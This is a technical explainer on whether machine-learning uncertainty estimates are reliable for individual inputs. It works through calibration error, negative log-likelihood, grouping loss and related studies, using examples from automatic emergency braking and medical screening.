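# Evaluating whether machine-learning uncertainty estimates are reliable for individual inputs in safety-critical use

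## What does an uncertainty estimate say about a single input?

Uncertainty quantification in machine learning is the study of how likely a model's outputs are to be wrong. An image classifier may attach a probability to the label "pedestrian", and a weather model may give a range for tomorrow's maximum temperature instead of one figure. An uncertainty estimator is the method that produces such a probability or range. Researchers mostly judge estimators by averages over thousands of test cases. But a doctor, a flight crew or a braking controller acts on one case at a time, and a good average does not obviously justify trusting the estimate for that case.

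### Inputs, outcomes and the true probability

For example, a car's emergency braking system might use a classifier whose input, x, is one camera frame of the road ahead. The outcome, y, is whether a pedestrian is in the car's path. Most frames are clear, but occasionally low sun behind a crossing washes out part of the image. For each frame, the model outputs a distribution over the outcomes. Since there are only two, the distribution can be given as a single number, q(x), the model's stated probability of a pedestrian in the path. q(x) should match the true conditional probability p(x), the chance of a pedestrian in the path given exactly this frame.

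The second quantity, p(x), describes all the scenes that would produce the same pixels, although in any one scene the pedestrian is either there or not. If 30 out of every 100 such scenes contain a pedestrian, then p(x) = 0.30, and a model that outputs 0.30 has used all the information the frame contains about whether a pedestrian is there. Adding a radar changes x, so the same street corner at the same moment gets a different p(x). The estimate is reliable at x, within a tolerance ε, if |q(x) − p(x)| ≤ ε. This is hard to check because the same pixels almost never recur and nobody can observe p(x) directly.

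Uncertainty estimates also take forms other than class probabilities. For a numerical outcome, such as the distance to an obstacle, a model may output a best guess with a variance (18 metres, with a standard deviation of 2) or an interval (14 to 22 metres, with 95% probability). A prediction set lists plausible outcomes, such as {pedestrian, cyclist}, with a stated probability that the true outcome is among them. All of these are claims about the outcomes at x, but some are more detailed than others. The 95% interval is correct at x if the obstacle lies between 14 and 22 metres in 95% of scenes with the same pixels as x. The interval does not specify where in that range the obstacle is.

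### Where the numbers come from

Six kinds of estimator come up again and again:

- Softmax is the built-in probability of an ordinary classifier. The network computes a raw score for each class, and the softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides each by their sum. With scores a for "pedestrian" and b for "no pedestrian", the probability of a pedestrian is exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)), so scores of 4 and 1 give 0.95.
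- For a deep ensemble, engineers train several networks separately on the same task and average their outputs. The spread between the networks serves as a measure of uncertainty.
- Monte Carlo dropout gets a similar spread out of one network, by running the same input through it many times and switching off a random selection of its internal units on each pass.
- A Gaussian process treats the unknown function from inputs to outcomes as random, and infers its value at x from training examples that resemble x. Where there are few such examples, the variance is large.
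- An evidential network outputs, in one pass, the parameters of a distribution over the class probabilities themselves. That lets it separate the 0.5 of a fair coin from the 0.5 of having no idea.
- Conformal prediction wraps around any existing model. The engineer runs the model on labelled cases that played no part in training, scores how badly its output fits each true answer, and finds the score that (say) 95% of those cases stay under. For a new input, the prediction set contains every outcome that stays under the same line.

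An automatic system usually needs one number to compare with a threshold, so engineers reduce these outputs further. *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain* (Aravantinos and Schlicht) lists several ways to do this for softmax, including one minus the probability of the winning class and the gap between the two most probable classes. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) tested fourteen such reductions and found that a method could perform worse with the reduction its inventors proposed than with another.

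None of the six methods measures p(x) directly, and each can fail at a particular input in a different way. Softmax tends to be overconfident because, as Aravantinos and Schlicht explain, the training labels put all the probability on one class and so push the network to do the same. Softmax also cannot answer "none of the above". *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2024) gives the example of a zip-code reader that is shown a bug splattered across the page and must still divide a total probability of one among the ten digits. The networks in an ensemble can all give the same wrong answer, in which case the spread is small and the confidence is misplaced. Conformal prediction has a mathematical guarantee, but the guarantee is about the share of all cases in which the set contains the truth, and it assumes that new cases come from the same source as the held-out ones.

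### Noise and ignorance

Researchers commonly divide uncertainty by its cause. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome or the measurement. If glare saturates the camera so that a person and a signpost produce the same white smear, more training frames will not help the classifier tell them apart. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned. For example, a classifier might misread a silhouette that is clear to a human eye because its training data held only a few dozen low-sun frames. More low-sun frames would correct that error.

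The main practical reason to tell noise from ignorance is that they call for different repairs (a better sensor or a different task for noise, more data for ignorance). Telling them apart is hard in real systems. *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems* (Sicking, Akila and colleagues, 2022) attributes this to training sets that are very sparse samples of an enormous space of possible inputs. The low-sun frame shows the difficulty, since it can be both noisy and unfamiliar.

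A single probability does not show whether the models behind it agree. If all four networks in an ensemble output 0.5 for a frame, their average is the same as if two output 0.02 and two output 0.98. When the losses from braking and not braking are fixed, the best decision based on the ensemble's output depends only on that average, so the disagreement does not change it. But the disagreement suggests that 0.5 may be far from p(x). Second-order predictors, which output a distribution over probabilities, are meant to preserve this information.

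### One decision at a time

In safety-critical use, an uncertainty estimate triggers an action when it crosses a threshold. A landing aid that locates the runway by camera can signal the crew to abort the approach once its position estimate becomes too uncertain. Rudner and Toner describe a classifier that screens retinal scans for disease. It would not label a patient with a 0.1% or a 30% chance of disease as diseased, but a doctor would probably treat the two patients differently. A patient's treatment can therefore depend on whether the estimate is right for that particular scan.

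The braking system's threshold depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Let M be the harm from missing a pedestrian and F the harm from a needless emergency stop. Braking is the better choice when p(x) × M > (1 − p(x)) × F, or equivalently when p(x) > F / (F + M). If a miss is 19 times as bad as a needless stop, the car should brake whenever p(x) exceeds 0.05. But the car doesn't have p(x), so it compares q(x) with 0.05 instead.

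Now suppose the classifier outputs q(x) = 0.004 for 10,000 different frames (the figures are invented). Of these, 9,900 are clear, and 10 of the clear frames contain a pedestrian. The other 100 have low sun, and 30 of those contain one. In total, 40 of the 10,000 frames contain a pedestrian, or 0.4%. This frequency matches the stated probability exactly, so by the usual definition the classifier is perfectly calibrated on this group. Yet the true rate is about 0.001 in the clear frames and 0.30 in the low-sun frames, so the output is about four times the true rate for the clear frames and 1/75 of it for the low-sun frames. (The 0.30 is itself an average, and the probability will be higher in some low-sun frames.) The car brakes in none of the 10,000 frames, which is the correct decision in the clear ones. At a probability of 0.30, however, not braking has an expected loss equivalent to 5.7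 needless stops, about eight times the 0.7 for braking.

A real car processes many frames a second and often gets another chance after a mistake. However, glare tends to last from one frame to the next, so the same mistake can repeat until it is too late to stop.

An estimator can be calibrated on average while overstating the risk in clear frames and understating it in low-sun frames, and the extra caution in the clear frames does not protect a pedestrian in a low-sun frame. Average calibration therefore can't justify a system the way collision counts can. Regulators count collisions, and a braking system that prevents far more of them than it causes is worth having even if it fails in a particular frame. Sicking and colleagues make the requirement depend on how the estimator is used. One that only collects information for later improvements may only need to be accurate on average, but one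 that triggers actions has to be accurate in individual critical scenarios. In those scenarios, a slight overestimate of the uncertainty may even be welcome as a safety margin.

The hardware in the example is now common. *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, 2026) reports that manufacturers have met their pledge to fit automatic emergency braking to nearly all vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds sold in the US. Braking for pedestrians is still harder. A stricter federal rule covers potential collisions with pedestrians at up to 45 mph, and *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reports a proposal to move its deadline from 2029 to 2031 on the grounds that the technology has progressed less than expected.

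Low sun is also an ordinary driving condition. In October 2024 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into crashes of Tesla cars in sun glare, fog or airborne dust while the company's camera-based driver assistance system, Full Self-Driving, was engaged. In one crash, the car struck and killed a pedestrian. By March 2026, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) listed nine incidents. In the crashes investigators had reviewed, the system either did not detect the conditions that impaired its vision or alerted the driver only immediately before impact. According to Tesla's own analysis, a later update to the detection software might have affected three of the nine. The investigation was still running in July, when NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) included a question about which reduced-visibility conditions the system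 cannot recognise. Full Self-Driving is a different product from an emergency brake, and the regulator is concerned with warnings, not the accuracy of a stated probability. It is still a relevant parallel because a mechanism for noticing degraded vision seems to have failed in the conditions it was meant to detect.

### Three different demands

People who ask for "good uncertainty" may mean any of three things. They may want the stated probability to be correct at x, so that a stated 0.30 is a true probability of 0.30. They may want errors to come first when cases are sorted from most to least uncertain, so that a human reviewer with limited time checks the cases that most need it. Or they may want an alarm when an input is unlike anything in the training data.

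Uncertainty scores can rank inputs very well even if every score is wrong, because dividing them all by ten would leave the order unchanged. An unfamiliar input is also not necessarily one the model is likely to get wrong. A pedestrian in a carnival costume may be unlike anything in the training set but still clearly a person, so a probability of 0.99 and an alarm for unfamiliarity can both be correct. A figure behind the frosted glass of a bus shelter may be a familiar sight but still too ambiguous to classify reliably.

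Sicking and colleagues claim that an estimator with the right uncertainty at each data point can also solve downstream tasks, such as catching errors and spotting unfamiliar inputs. This holds for catching errors if the class probabilities are exact, because no other use of the same input can rank the likely mistakes better. The claim seems too strong for unfamiliar inputs, as the carnival costume shows, unless the estimator reports uncertainty from lack of knowledge separately from the probability.

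The three also differ in experiments. Mucsányi and colleagues built 18 estimators on the same type of network and tested them on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They measured ranking by how often a wrong prediction received a higher uncertainty than a correct one. Most methods scored very close to a plain softmax classifier. Two evidential methods did clearly better, but they classified less accurately, and their lead disappeared when methods were compared at similar accuracy.

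Different methods did best on calibration. Temperature scaling, which divides the raw scores by one constant before the softmax, ranked errors no better than the plain classifier but greatly reduced the expected calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy). To test detection of unfamiliar inputs, the researchers mixed ordinary photographs with ones corrupted enough to lower accuracy by 27%. The best detector was the Mahalanobis method, which measures how far the network's internal representation of an input lies from those of the training data. On ordinary photographs, the same method was useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. The detection test also somewhat favored it, because the researchers had trained only this method to detect corruptions of exactly that strength, and its advantage disappeared at the next level up. All of these scores are averages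 over a test set, so the experiment shows that ranking errors, calibration and detecting unfamiliar inputs are different demands, but not whether any method meets them for a given input x.

Aravantinos and Schlicht would not require an uncertainty estimate to have a correct value. They picture two classifiers that identify the same pedestrian but attach different uncertainties, and see no easy way to decide which is more reliable, because the uncertainty has no ground truth. They argue that, for a safety engineer, a fault is either present or absent, so it is enough to set a threshold and count how many faults it catches. This greatly simplifies the problem and may well be the practical choice for a fixed function with a fixed threshold. But it does not ensure calibrated probabilities, which engineers would need to recalculate the threshold when the consequences of errors change. The share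 of faults caught is also an average, so if the test set contains only a handful of low-sun faults, missing all of them will barely change it.

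## What do calibration error and negative log-likelihood measure?

Papers on uncertainty estimators mostly report expected calibration error (ECE) and negative log-likelihood (NLL). Engineers can compute both without knowing p(x), using only the stated probabilities and the outcomes in a test set. The two metrics are sensitive to different mistakes. ECE compares probabilities with frequencies over groups of cases, so errors within a group can cancel. NLL scores each case before averaging, so errors can't cancel in this way, but it has other problems.

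### Calibration error and its bins

A classifier is calibrated if, among all the cases to which it gives a probability q, the outcome happens in a share q of them. A test set seldom contains many cases with exactly the same q, so ECE pools cases with similar ones. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, use the common version. They divide the range from 0 to 1 into B bins of equal width and sort the predictions by the probability of the model's top class, its confidence. Then

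ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|, summed over the bins b = 1, …, B,

where N is the number of predictions, n_b is the number in bin b, acc(b) is the share of those that are right and conf(b) is their mean confidence. For example, suppose 800 of 1,000 predictions fall in a bin with a mean confidence of 0.95, and 90% of them are right. The other 200 have a mean confidence of 0.65, and 75% of them are right. The ECE is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.06. The model is overconfident in one bin and underconfident in the other, and the absolute values keep these two errors from cancelling. Nothing keeps errors from cancelling inside a bin.

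The choice of bins therefore matters. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, prove that, with unlimited data, binning can only lower the measured error. For any fixed set of bins, they construct a case where the binned error is zero and the true calibration error is at least 0.49. They also tested a recalibrated image classifier on 25,000 photographs from ImageNet. With 15 bins, a common choice, its calibration error came out at about 0.02. Finer bins showed that the real error was at least twice that. (They used the root mean square of the gaps, but found the same pattern with ECE.)

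Very narrow bins have the opposite problem. If a bin holds 100 cases and the model's confidence of 0.9 is exactly right, the observed accuracy will still differ from 0.9 by about 0.024 on average, by chance. ECE counts such gaps as calibration error. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) shows that this bias disappears only if the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of test cases, and cites a proposal to make the number of bins proportional to the cube root of the sample size. With a proportionality constant of one, this gives about 22 bins for 10,000 cases.

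In extreme cases, ECE can jump when the model hardly changes. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) gives an example with two equally common inputs, one always negative and one always positive. A model that outputs 0.5 for both is perfectly calibrated. If its outputs shift to 0.499 for the negative input and 0.501 for the positive one, the exact calibration error (without bins) rises from 0 to 0.499. With an odd number of bins, both outputs fall in the middle bin and the ECE stays at zero. With an even number, a boundary at 0.5 separates them and the ECE is also 0.499. The second model is nevertheless more useful, since its outputs separate the two inputs perfectly.

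Real models come somewhat close to this because their confidences cluster. Nixon and colleagues note that one or two bins near 1 often contribute most of a neural network's ECE. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) asked language models to state their confidence from 0 to 100 and found that most of the stated confidences were one of a few round numbers, such as 95 and 100. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, moving from 10 to 20 bins changed the ECE by up to about 13% of its value.

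ECE also usually ignores every class except the most likely one, although a doctor may care a lot about the second most likely disease. Nixon and colleagues tested histogram binning, a recalibration method that replaces each probability with the frequency observed in its bin. On ImageNet it cut the ECE from 0.067 to 0.015, but it cut the error computed class by class only from 0.224 to 0.181. A variant that recalibrated each class separately had the lowest class-by-class error, 0.156, but its ECE of 0.083 was worse than the original model's.

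Researchers have proposed fixes, such as using bins with equal numbers of cases or, in *V-ECE* (2026), replacing the bins with a trained classifier. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, still describes ECE as the metric publications usually report. Even a perfect estimate of calibration error would only compare stated probabilities with average frequencies.

### Scoring each case

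NLL is the average of −log q(y_i | x_i), where q(y_i | x_i) is the probability the model assigned to the outcome that occurred in case i. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. If the model assigns 0.99 to one of two outcomes, the penalty is 0.01 nats if that outcome occurs and 4.6 if the other does. The penalty is infinite if an outcome occurs that the model gave probability 0. The Brier score is the average of (q(x_i) − y_i)², where q(x_i) is the predicted probability of the event and y_i is 1 if the event happened and 0 otherwise. Its penalty for a single case never exceeds 1.

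Both are strictly proper scoring rules, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the true probability. For a single input with true probability p, the expected Brier score of a forecast q is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is zero only when q = p. Some reasonable-looking scores favor a forecast other than p. If the penalty were the distance |q − y| and p were 0.3, a forecast of 0 would have the lowest expected penalty.

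The expected NLL splits in the same way, into KL(p‖q) + H(p). H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) is the entropy of the outcome, which measures how unpredictable it is. KL(p‖q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q is from p and is zero only if they are equal. Averaged over all inputs, the NLL is the mean entropy, which is the lowest value any predictions can achieve, plus the mean divergence between p(x) and q(x). NLL therefore responds to errors at individual inputs, including errors that ECE misses completely.

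### Calibration, grouping and noise

To see what ECE misses, let c be the frequency of the outcome among all inputs that share the same q. This is the average of p(x) over those inputs. The error at one input is then q − p = (q − c) + (c − p). Squaring it gives two squares and a cross term, 2(q − c)(c − p). Among inputs with the same q, the factor q − c is constant and c − p averages to zero, so the cross term vanishes. What remains is

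mean Brier score = mean (q − c)² + mean (c − p)² + mean p(1 − p).

The first term is the calibration loss, the second is the grouping loss, and the third is the irreducible loss. ECE estimates the average of |q − c|, so it depends only on the gap in the first term. Grouping loss is the variance of the true probability among inputs that receive the same score.

*Calibrating sufficiently* (Tasche, 2021) gives this proof for the Brier score, and *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) extends it to every proper score. For NLL, the three terms are the averages of KL(c‖q), KL(p‖c) and H(p). According to the survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021), statisticians first separated calibration loss from the rest in the 1970s and 1980s. Kull and Flach later split off the grouping loss. *Diagnostic Uncertainty Calibration* (2020), a paper on medical predictions, calls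 the whole distance between forecast and truth epistemic loss, which is the sum of the calibration and grouping losses.

Each term has to be reduced in a different way. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado show that recalibration, which only maps each stated probability to a new one, can reduce the calibration loss but not the grouping loss. Consistent with this, Mucsányi and colleagues found that temperature scaling improved calibration but not the ranking of errors. To reduce the grouping loss, the model has to use more of the information in x. Lowering the irreducible loss requires a better or additional sensor. ECE and NLL can also move in opposite directions. For example, averaging several calibrated models may improve the NLL, but the average is generally no longer calibrated.

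Charpentier and Fernandes Machado give an example with two equally common inputs, whose true probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. Suppose these are two kinds of medical scan. A model that ignores the scan and always outputs the base rate, 0.5, is perfectly calibrated, so its ECE is zero, but its output gives the doctor no information about any individual patient. Its Brier score is 0.25, made up of 0.16 in grouping loss and 0.09 in irreducible loss. A model that outputs 0.85 and 0.15 has a much lower Brier score, 0.0925, but it is slightly underconfident, so its ECE is 0.05 and choosing by ECE alone would favor the first model.

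Even a calibrated classifier with the highest possible accuracy can give the wrong probability for every input, as Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) point out in *Beyond calibration*. For example, it might output 0.7 for a group of inputs, half with a true probability of 0.55 and half with 0.85. "Yes" is the best guess for all of them, so the accuracy can't be improved. But a user who acts only when the probability is above 0.8 would wrongly hold back in half the cases. Perez-Lebel and colleagues also found grouping loss in real vision and language networks.

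### A rare failure in the averages

Suppose a car's perception system assigns 0.99 confidence to its predictions in every scene. In 99.9% of scenes, those predictions are correct 99% of the time, but in the other 0.1%, where the sun is low, they are correct only half the time.

Overall, it is right in 0.999 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0.5 = 98.951% of scenes, so the ECE is about 0.0005. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* suggests that risk-averse users look at the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin. Here that is also about 0.0005, because all the scenes have the same stated probability and so fall in the same bin.

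The failure raises NLL only slightly. In a low-sun scene, the divergence between the true 0.5 and the stated 0.99 is large, at 1.61 nats, but these scenes are one in a thousand, so they add only 0.0016 nats to the average, raising it from a floor of 0.0566 to 0.0583. More than 99% of the increase is grouping loss. An engineer could bring the ECE to zero by recalibrating every 0.99 to 0.98951, but the predictions for low-sun scenes would be about as wrong as before.

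A test set of 10,000 scenes would contain about ten with low sun. At that size, even a perfectly calibrated estimator that assigned 0.99 to every scene would show an ECE of about 0.0008 by chance, which is more than the flawed estimator's true ECE. The standard error of the NLL would be about 0.0047, three times the increase from the failure. The test set would need roughly 340,000 scenes for that increase to reach two standard errors.

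Even then, someone would have to know the floor, and in practice nobody does because it depends on p(x). Perez-Lebel and colleagues note that a Brier score of 0.15 could come from an optimal forecaster of a noisy outcome or a poor forecaster of a predictable one. They mention that p(x) can be estimated in the special case where data have several labels per case, but most test sets have only one.

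More data cannot show whether a bad subset exists if the test uses only stated probabilities and outcomes. Suppose that in a second world the system has no bad subset and is right with probability 0.98951 in every scene, but still always states 0.99. The joint distribution of stated probabilities and outcomes is the same in both worlds, so ECE, NLL, the Brier score and any other function of them are the same too. Yet the stated confidence is off by about 0.0005 in every scene of the second world, compared with 0.49 in the scenes that matter most in the first.

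If the floor were known, we could calculate the excess Brier score, which is the mean squared error of the stated probabilities. In the first world it is 0.00024, so at most 2.4% of scenes can have an error above 0.1, because a larger share would push the mean higher. This is a guarantee about individual inputs, but it doesn't identify the scenes with large errors, and the limit is 24 times their actual share.

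### Numerical outcomes

When the outcome is a number, such as the distance to an obstacle, the model can output a probability distribution, and testers check its quantiles. If the stated 90% quantile is 22 metres, the obstacle should be closer than that with probability 0.9. A model has average calibration if, for every level τ between 0 and 1, the outcome falls below the stated τ-quantile in a fraction τ of all cases. The usual calibration error for regression is the sum, over a series of levels, of the squared difference between the level and the observed fraction of outcomes below that quantile.

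As in classification, a model can easily be calibrated in this sense without being informative. It can predict the overall distribution of distances for every camera image. Its 90% intervals can also contain 99% of outcomes in clear weather but 81% in fog, which averages to 90% if the two conditions are equally common.

Binning can also hide calibration error when the outcome is continuous. For each test case, testers can compute the probability the model gave to a value at or below the one observed. If the model has average calibration, these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Kipnis (2026), in *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing*, simulates 5,000 test cases in which the density of these probabilities swings above and below the even level 50 times. The true calibration error is 0.127. With 10 or 50 bins, every bin covers a whole number of swings, so the expected binned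 error is zero. More bins reveal the pattern, but with more than 303, each bin has too few cases for any test to guarantee a combined rate of false alarms and misses below 10%.

NLL also applies to regression, where it uses a probability density instead of a probability. For a Gaussian forecast with mean μ and standard deviation σ, each case with observed value y contributes ½ log(2πσ²) + (y − μ)²/(2σ²). This contribution can be negative and depends on the units. Measuring in centimetres instead of metres adds 4.6 nats to it without changing the forecast.

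Regression has many other metrics, and they often conflict. Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)calibration*, compared 13 of them on 16 real and 10 synthetic datasets. They trained an ensemble of five small networks on each dataset and ranked the datasets by how well the ensemble scored on each metric. NLL and the other proper scores mostly agreed with one another, as did most metrics based on bins or thresholds, but the two groups' rankings were sometimes partly reversed. On one dataset, the ensemble looked highly reliable by the proper scores but had its worst result by the threshold metrics.

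Some of this follows from the decomposition. Noisy outcomes raise the NLL even of a perfect estimator but don't affect its calibration error, so there is little reason for the two to rank datasets alike. Wibbeke and colleagues also recalibrated each real-data model with four standard methods and compared the metrics before and after. Those results are harder to explain by noise, because the noise in the outcomes stayed the same. For nearly every dataset and method, at least one metric improved while another got worse, so a developer who wanted to show that recalibration had worked could almost always find a metric to show it.

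To test which metrics to trust, the researchers simulated well-calibrated predictions and then distorted them in known ways. The proper scores generally failed to detect a 10% cut in all the stated standard deviations. That isn't surprising, because the cut raises the expected NLL of a Gaussian forecast by only 0.012 nats. This is less than 1% of an NLL of around 1.4, and the researchers counted only changes above 3%. The percentage also depends on the units of the outcome, so the cut-off is somewhat arbitrary for NLL. They recommend the expected normalized calibration error, which groups cases into bins by stated standard deviation and compares the stated values in each bin with the size of the actual errors. This metric detected most of the distortions but was less reliable on small datasets.

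An earlier comparison had a different favourite. Kristoffersson Lind, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep regression*, tested four metrics on simulated data, where they knew the true distribution. Two were NLL and the quantile calibration error described above. The other two measure ranking. Spearman's rank correlation compares the order of the uncertainties with the order of the errors. For AUSE, the area under the sparsification error, testers remove the most uncertain cases first and track the mean error of the rest. They then repeat this, removing the largest errors first, and AUSE is the area between the two curves. Lower is better for AUSE, calibration error and NLL. The results for an ensemble of five networks were:

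| Simulated data | AUSE, ensemble (true distribution) | Calibration error, ensemble | NLL, ensemble (true distribution) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant noise | 0.592 (0.592) | 0.0023 | −0.88 (−0.90) |
| Noise that varies with the input | 0.233 (0.231) | 0.0001 | −0.11 (−0.15) |
| Outcomes on two separate curves | 0.007 (0.518) | 0.0229 | 0.81 (−0.79) |
| Gap in the training data | 0.602 (0.545) | 0.0145 | 36.4 (−1.59) |

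On the two-curve data, the ensemble predicted the midpoint between the curves, with a wide spread. Its AUSE was nearly perfect and far better than the true distribution's, even though outcomes at the midpoint are rare. On the last dataset, the ensemble had seen no training examples from the middle 30% of the input range and was confidently wrong there. Its NLL was 38 nats above the floor, but its calibration error was lower than on the two-curve data.

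Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues still prefer calibration error overall, because it needs the fewest test cases to give a stable value and has a known best value of zero. They accept that it doesn't capture how wrong the predictions can be. For example, when they added noise to the images in a test with a real stereo-camera network, the average error rose more than fivefold, but the calibration error improved from 0.27 to 0.17. Wibbeke and colleagues tested whether metrics detect planted faults, which is a different question, so the two studies can disagree about the best metric without either being wrong.

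The 2024 study also advises against rank correlation, but that advice looks doubtful. The researchers report a correlation of only 0.03 between the true standard deviations and the errors when the noise varied with the input. The correlation should be about 0.5 for the noise they describe, so they may have computed it incorrectly.

Both studies suggest that about 1,000 test cases are enough for stable results. That may be true of the averages, but a set of 1,000 scenes would contain, on average, only one low-sun scene like those in the example above.

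### What the averages are good for

The unknown irreducible loss matters much less when engineers compare two models on the same inputs, because it is the same for both and cancels when they subtract one expected NLL from the other. The model with the lower expected NLL has the smaller average divergence from p(x). This is a good reason to prefer it, though it may still be worse on some inputs.

A large calibration error can also show that an estimator is unreliable for individual inputs. Since c is the average of p(x) over the inputs that share a score, the gap |q − c| can't be larger than the average of |q − p| over the same inputs. The true calibration error is therefore a lower bound on the average error at individual inputs. If it is 0.05, after allowing for chance, then at least some inputs have a stated probability that is wrong by 0.05 or more. However, the calibration error can be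 zero even when the errors are large at every input.

The strongest argument for calibration concerns decisions. Gopalan and Hu imagine someone who loses 0.1 by carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 0.9 by getting caught in the rain without one. If the person knows the true probabilities, the best policy is to carry the umbrella whenever the chance of rain is at least 0.1. They show that the same policy is best with any calibrated forecast if the person has no other information, and that for every other decision too, the best policy is to treat the forecast as the true probability. If the forecast is miscalibrated, the average loss from treating it this way is at most twice the calibration error, when payoffs range from 0 to 1.

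For the perception system, that loss is at most 0.001 per scene, so an operator who sees only the stated 0.99 would gain almost nothing by distrusting it. But an operator who also sees that the sun is low has a good reason to slow down, and measuring calibration separately for low-sun scenes would show why.

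## Have estimators with good averages failed on particular inputs?

Researchers have found estimators that do well on average but fail on particular inputs in image classification, language modeling, chemistry and medicine. They usually can't observe p(x), so most of the evidence is indirect. Some studies compare groups of inputs that share a score, and others refit a model many times to see whether a patient's predicted risk stays the same. The most direct evidence comes from simulations, where the researchers choose p(x).

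### Unequal accuracy at the same confidence

Perez-Lebel and colleagues point out that a calibrated classifier with the best possible accuracy can still give wrong probabilities for individual inputs, and they show how this could happen in a neural network. In a binary network, the score typically depends on one weighted sum of internal features, so two inputs can get the same score even if they differ in many other ways. In their constructed example, half of the inputs with a given score have a true probability above it, and the other half have a true probability below it by the same amount.

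At a score of 0.7, these true probabilities can be as far apart as 0.5 and 0.9 without lowering the accuracy. At 0.99, they can only be as far apart as 0.98 and 1. An uneven split allows larger errors at high scores, but only for a few inputs. For example, at most 2% of the inputs that a calibrated classifier scores at 0.99 can have a true probability of 0.5 or less. The low-sun scenes in the earlier perception example are such a minority.

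To look for the problem in real networks, the researchers needed to estimate grouping loss without knowing p(x). Their method works as follows:

1. Sort the test cases into 15 bins by the network's confidence in its top class.
2. In each bin, use half of the cases to fit a decision tree, which divides the inputs into regions according to the network's internal representation of them. The splits separate correct predictions from wrong ones as well as possible.
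3. Measure the accuracy in each region on the other half of the cases, because a tree also picks up chance patterns in the data used to fit it.
4. Compute the variance of these accuracies within each bin, and average it over the bins.

Suppose a network is right on 70% of the inputs where its confidence is 0.7, but on 60% in one half of those inputs and 80% in the other. The variance in accuracy between the halves is then 0.01. Since p(x) may also vary within each half, the true grouping loss is at least this large. The method corrects for chance differences between small regions and for variation from pooling slightly different scores in a bin. In simulations with a known grouping loss, the corrected estimate was close to the true value when the regions were small enough. The uncorrected estimate was much too high.

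Perez-Lebel and colleagues applied the method to 27 image networks trained on ImageNet. They tested the networks on ordinary ImageNet photographs, heavily corrupted versions of them, and ImageNet-R, a collection of 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of the same kinds of objects. They also tested BART, a language model already trained to judge whether a question belonged to a given topic. The table shows results for BART and for ConvNeXt Large, the most accurate image network on ordinary photographs.

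| Network and test data | Accuracy | Calibration loss | Grouping loss (at least) | Grouping loss after recalibration (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt Large, ordinary photographs | 84.1% | 0.015 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| ConvNeXt Large, mixed corruptions | 40.1% | 0.002 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| ConvNeXt Large, snow only | 43.8% | 0.002 | 0.030 | 0.031 |
| ConvNeXt Large, renditions | 34.8% | 0.029 | 0.055 | 0.060 |
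| BART, topics seen in training | 88.2% | 0.026 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| BART, unseen topics | 71.1% | 0.091 | 0.015 | 0.015 |

On the snowy images, the calibration loss is only 0.002, but the grouping loss is at least 15 times as large. On the renditions, a grouping loss of 0.060 means that the recalibrated confidence typically differs from the true chance of being right by about 0.2 (a root-mean-square difference of 0.17 or 0.24, depending on whether the Brier score counts both outcomes or one). Some of this variation comes from the type of rendition. At similar confidence, the networks were right more often than average on sketches and less often on embroidery, cartoons and tattoos.

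Recalibration removed nearly all of the image networks' calibration loss but left the grouping loss about the same. The researchers had fitted the recalibration on half of the shifted images. This favoured recalibration, because engineers seldom have labelled examples of a shift before they meet it in operation.

These were severe tests, and few people would deploy a classifier that is right only a third of the time. On familiar data, the researchers found little or no grouping loss, which is reassuring about large groups of inputs but not about rare ones. Grouping loss is a variance and can't be negative, yet the estimates for several networks on ordinary photographs were −0.001 or −0.002, so the method's noise is at least about that large. The rare low-sun failure in the earlier example added only 0.00024 to the Brier score, so the method would probably have missed it.

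### Consistency and adaptivity

For numerical predictions, Pernot (2023), in *Calibration in Machine Learning Uncertainty Quantification*, distinguishes two ways to check uncertainty estimates in more detail than an overall average. Both use the z-score, Z, the prediction error divided by the stated standard deviation. If the stated standard deviations are right, Z² averages 1. An estimator is consistent if Z² averages 1 at every level of stated uncertainty, and adaptive if it does so at every value of the input features, such as molecular weight.

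In one of the synthetic datasets in Pernot's *Validation of uncertainty quantification metrics* (2023), the noise depends on the input, but every prediction has the same stated standard deviation, set to match the noise overall. The average of Z² is 1, and because every prediction has the same stated uncertainty, the estimator is also consistent. But it overstates the uncertainty where the noise is low and understates it where the noise is high.

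Some average checks can miss uncertainties that are assigned to the wrong predictions. In another dataset, Pernot shuffled correct uncertainties among the predictions. The variance of the errors was still 0.98 times the average stated variance, so comparing the two would have revealed almost no problem. The variance of the z-scores (each error divided by its stated uncertainty) should be about 1 but was 53.8, because some large errors now had very small uncertainties. A test therefore needs to keep each error paired with its own stated uncertainty.

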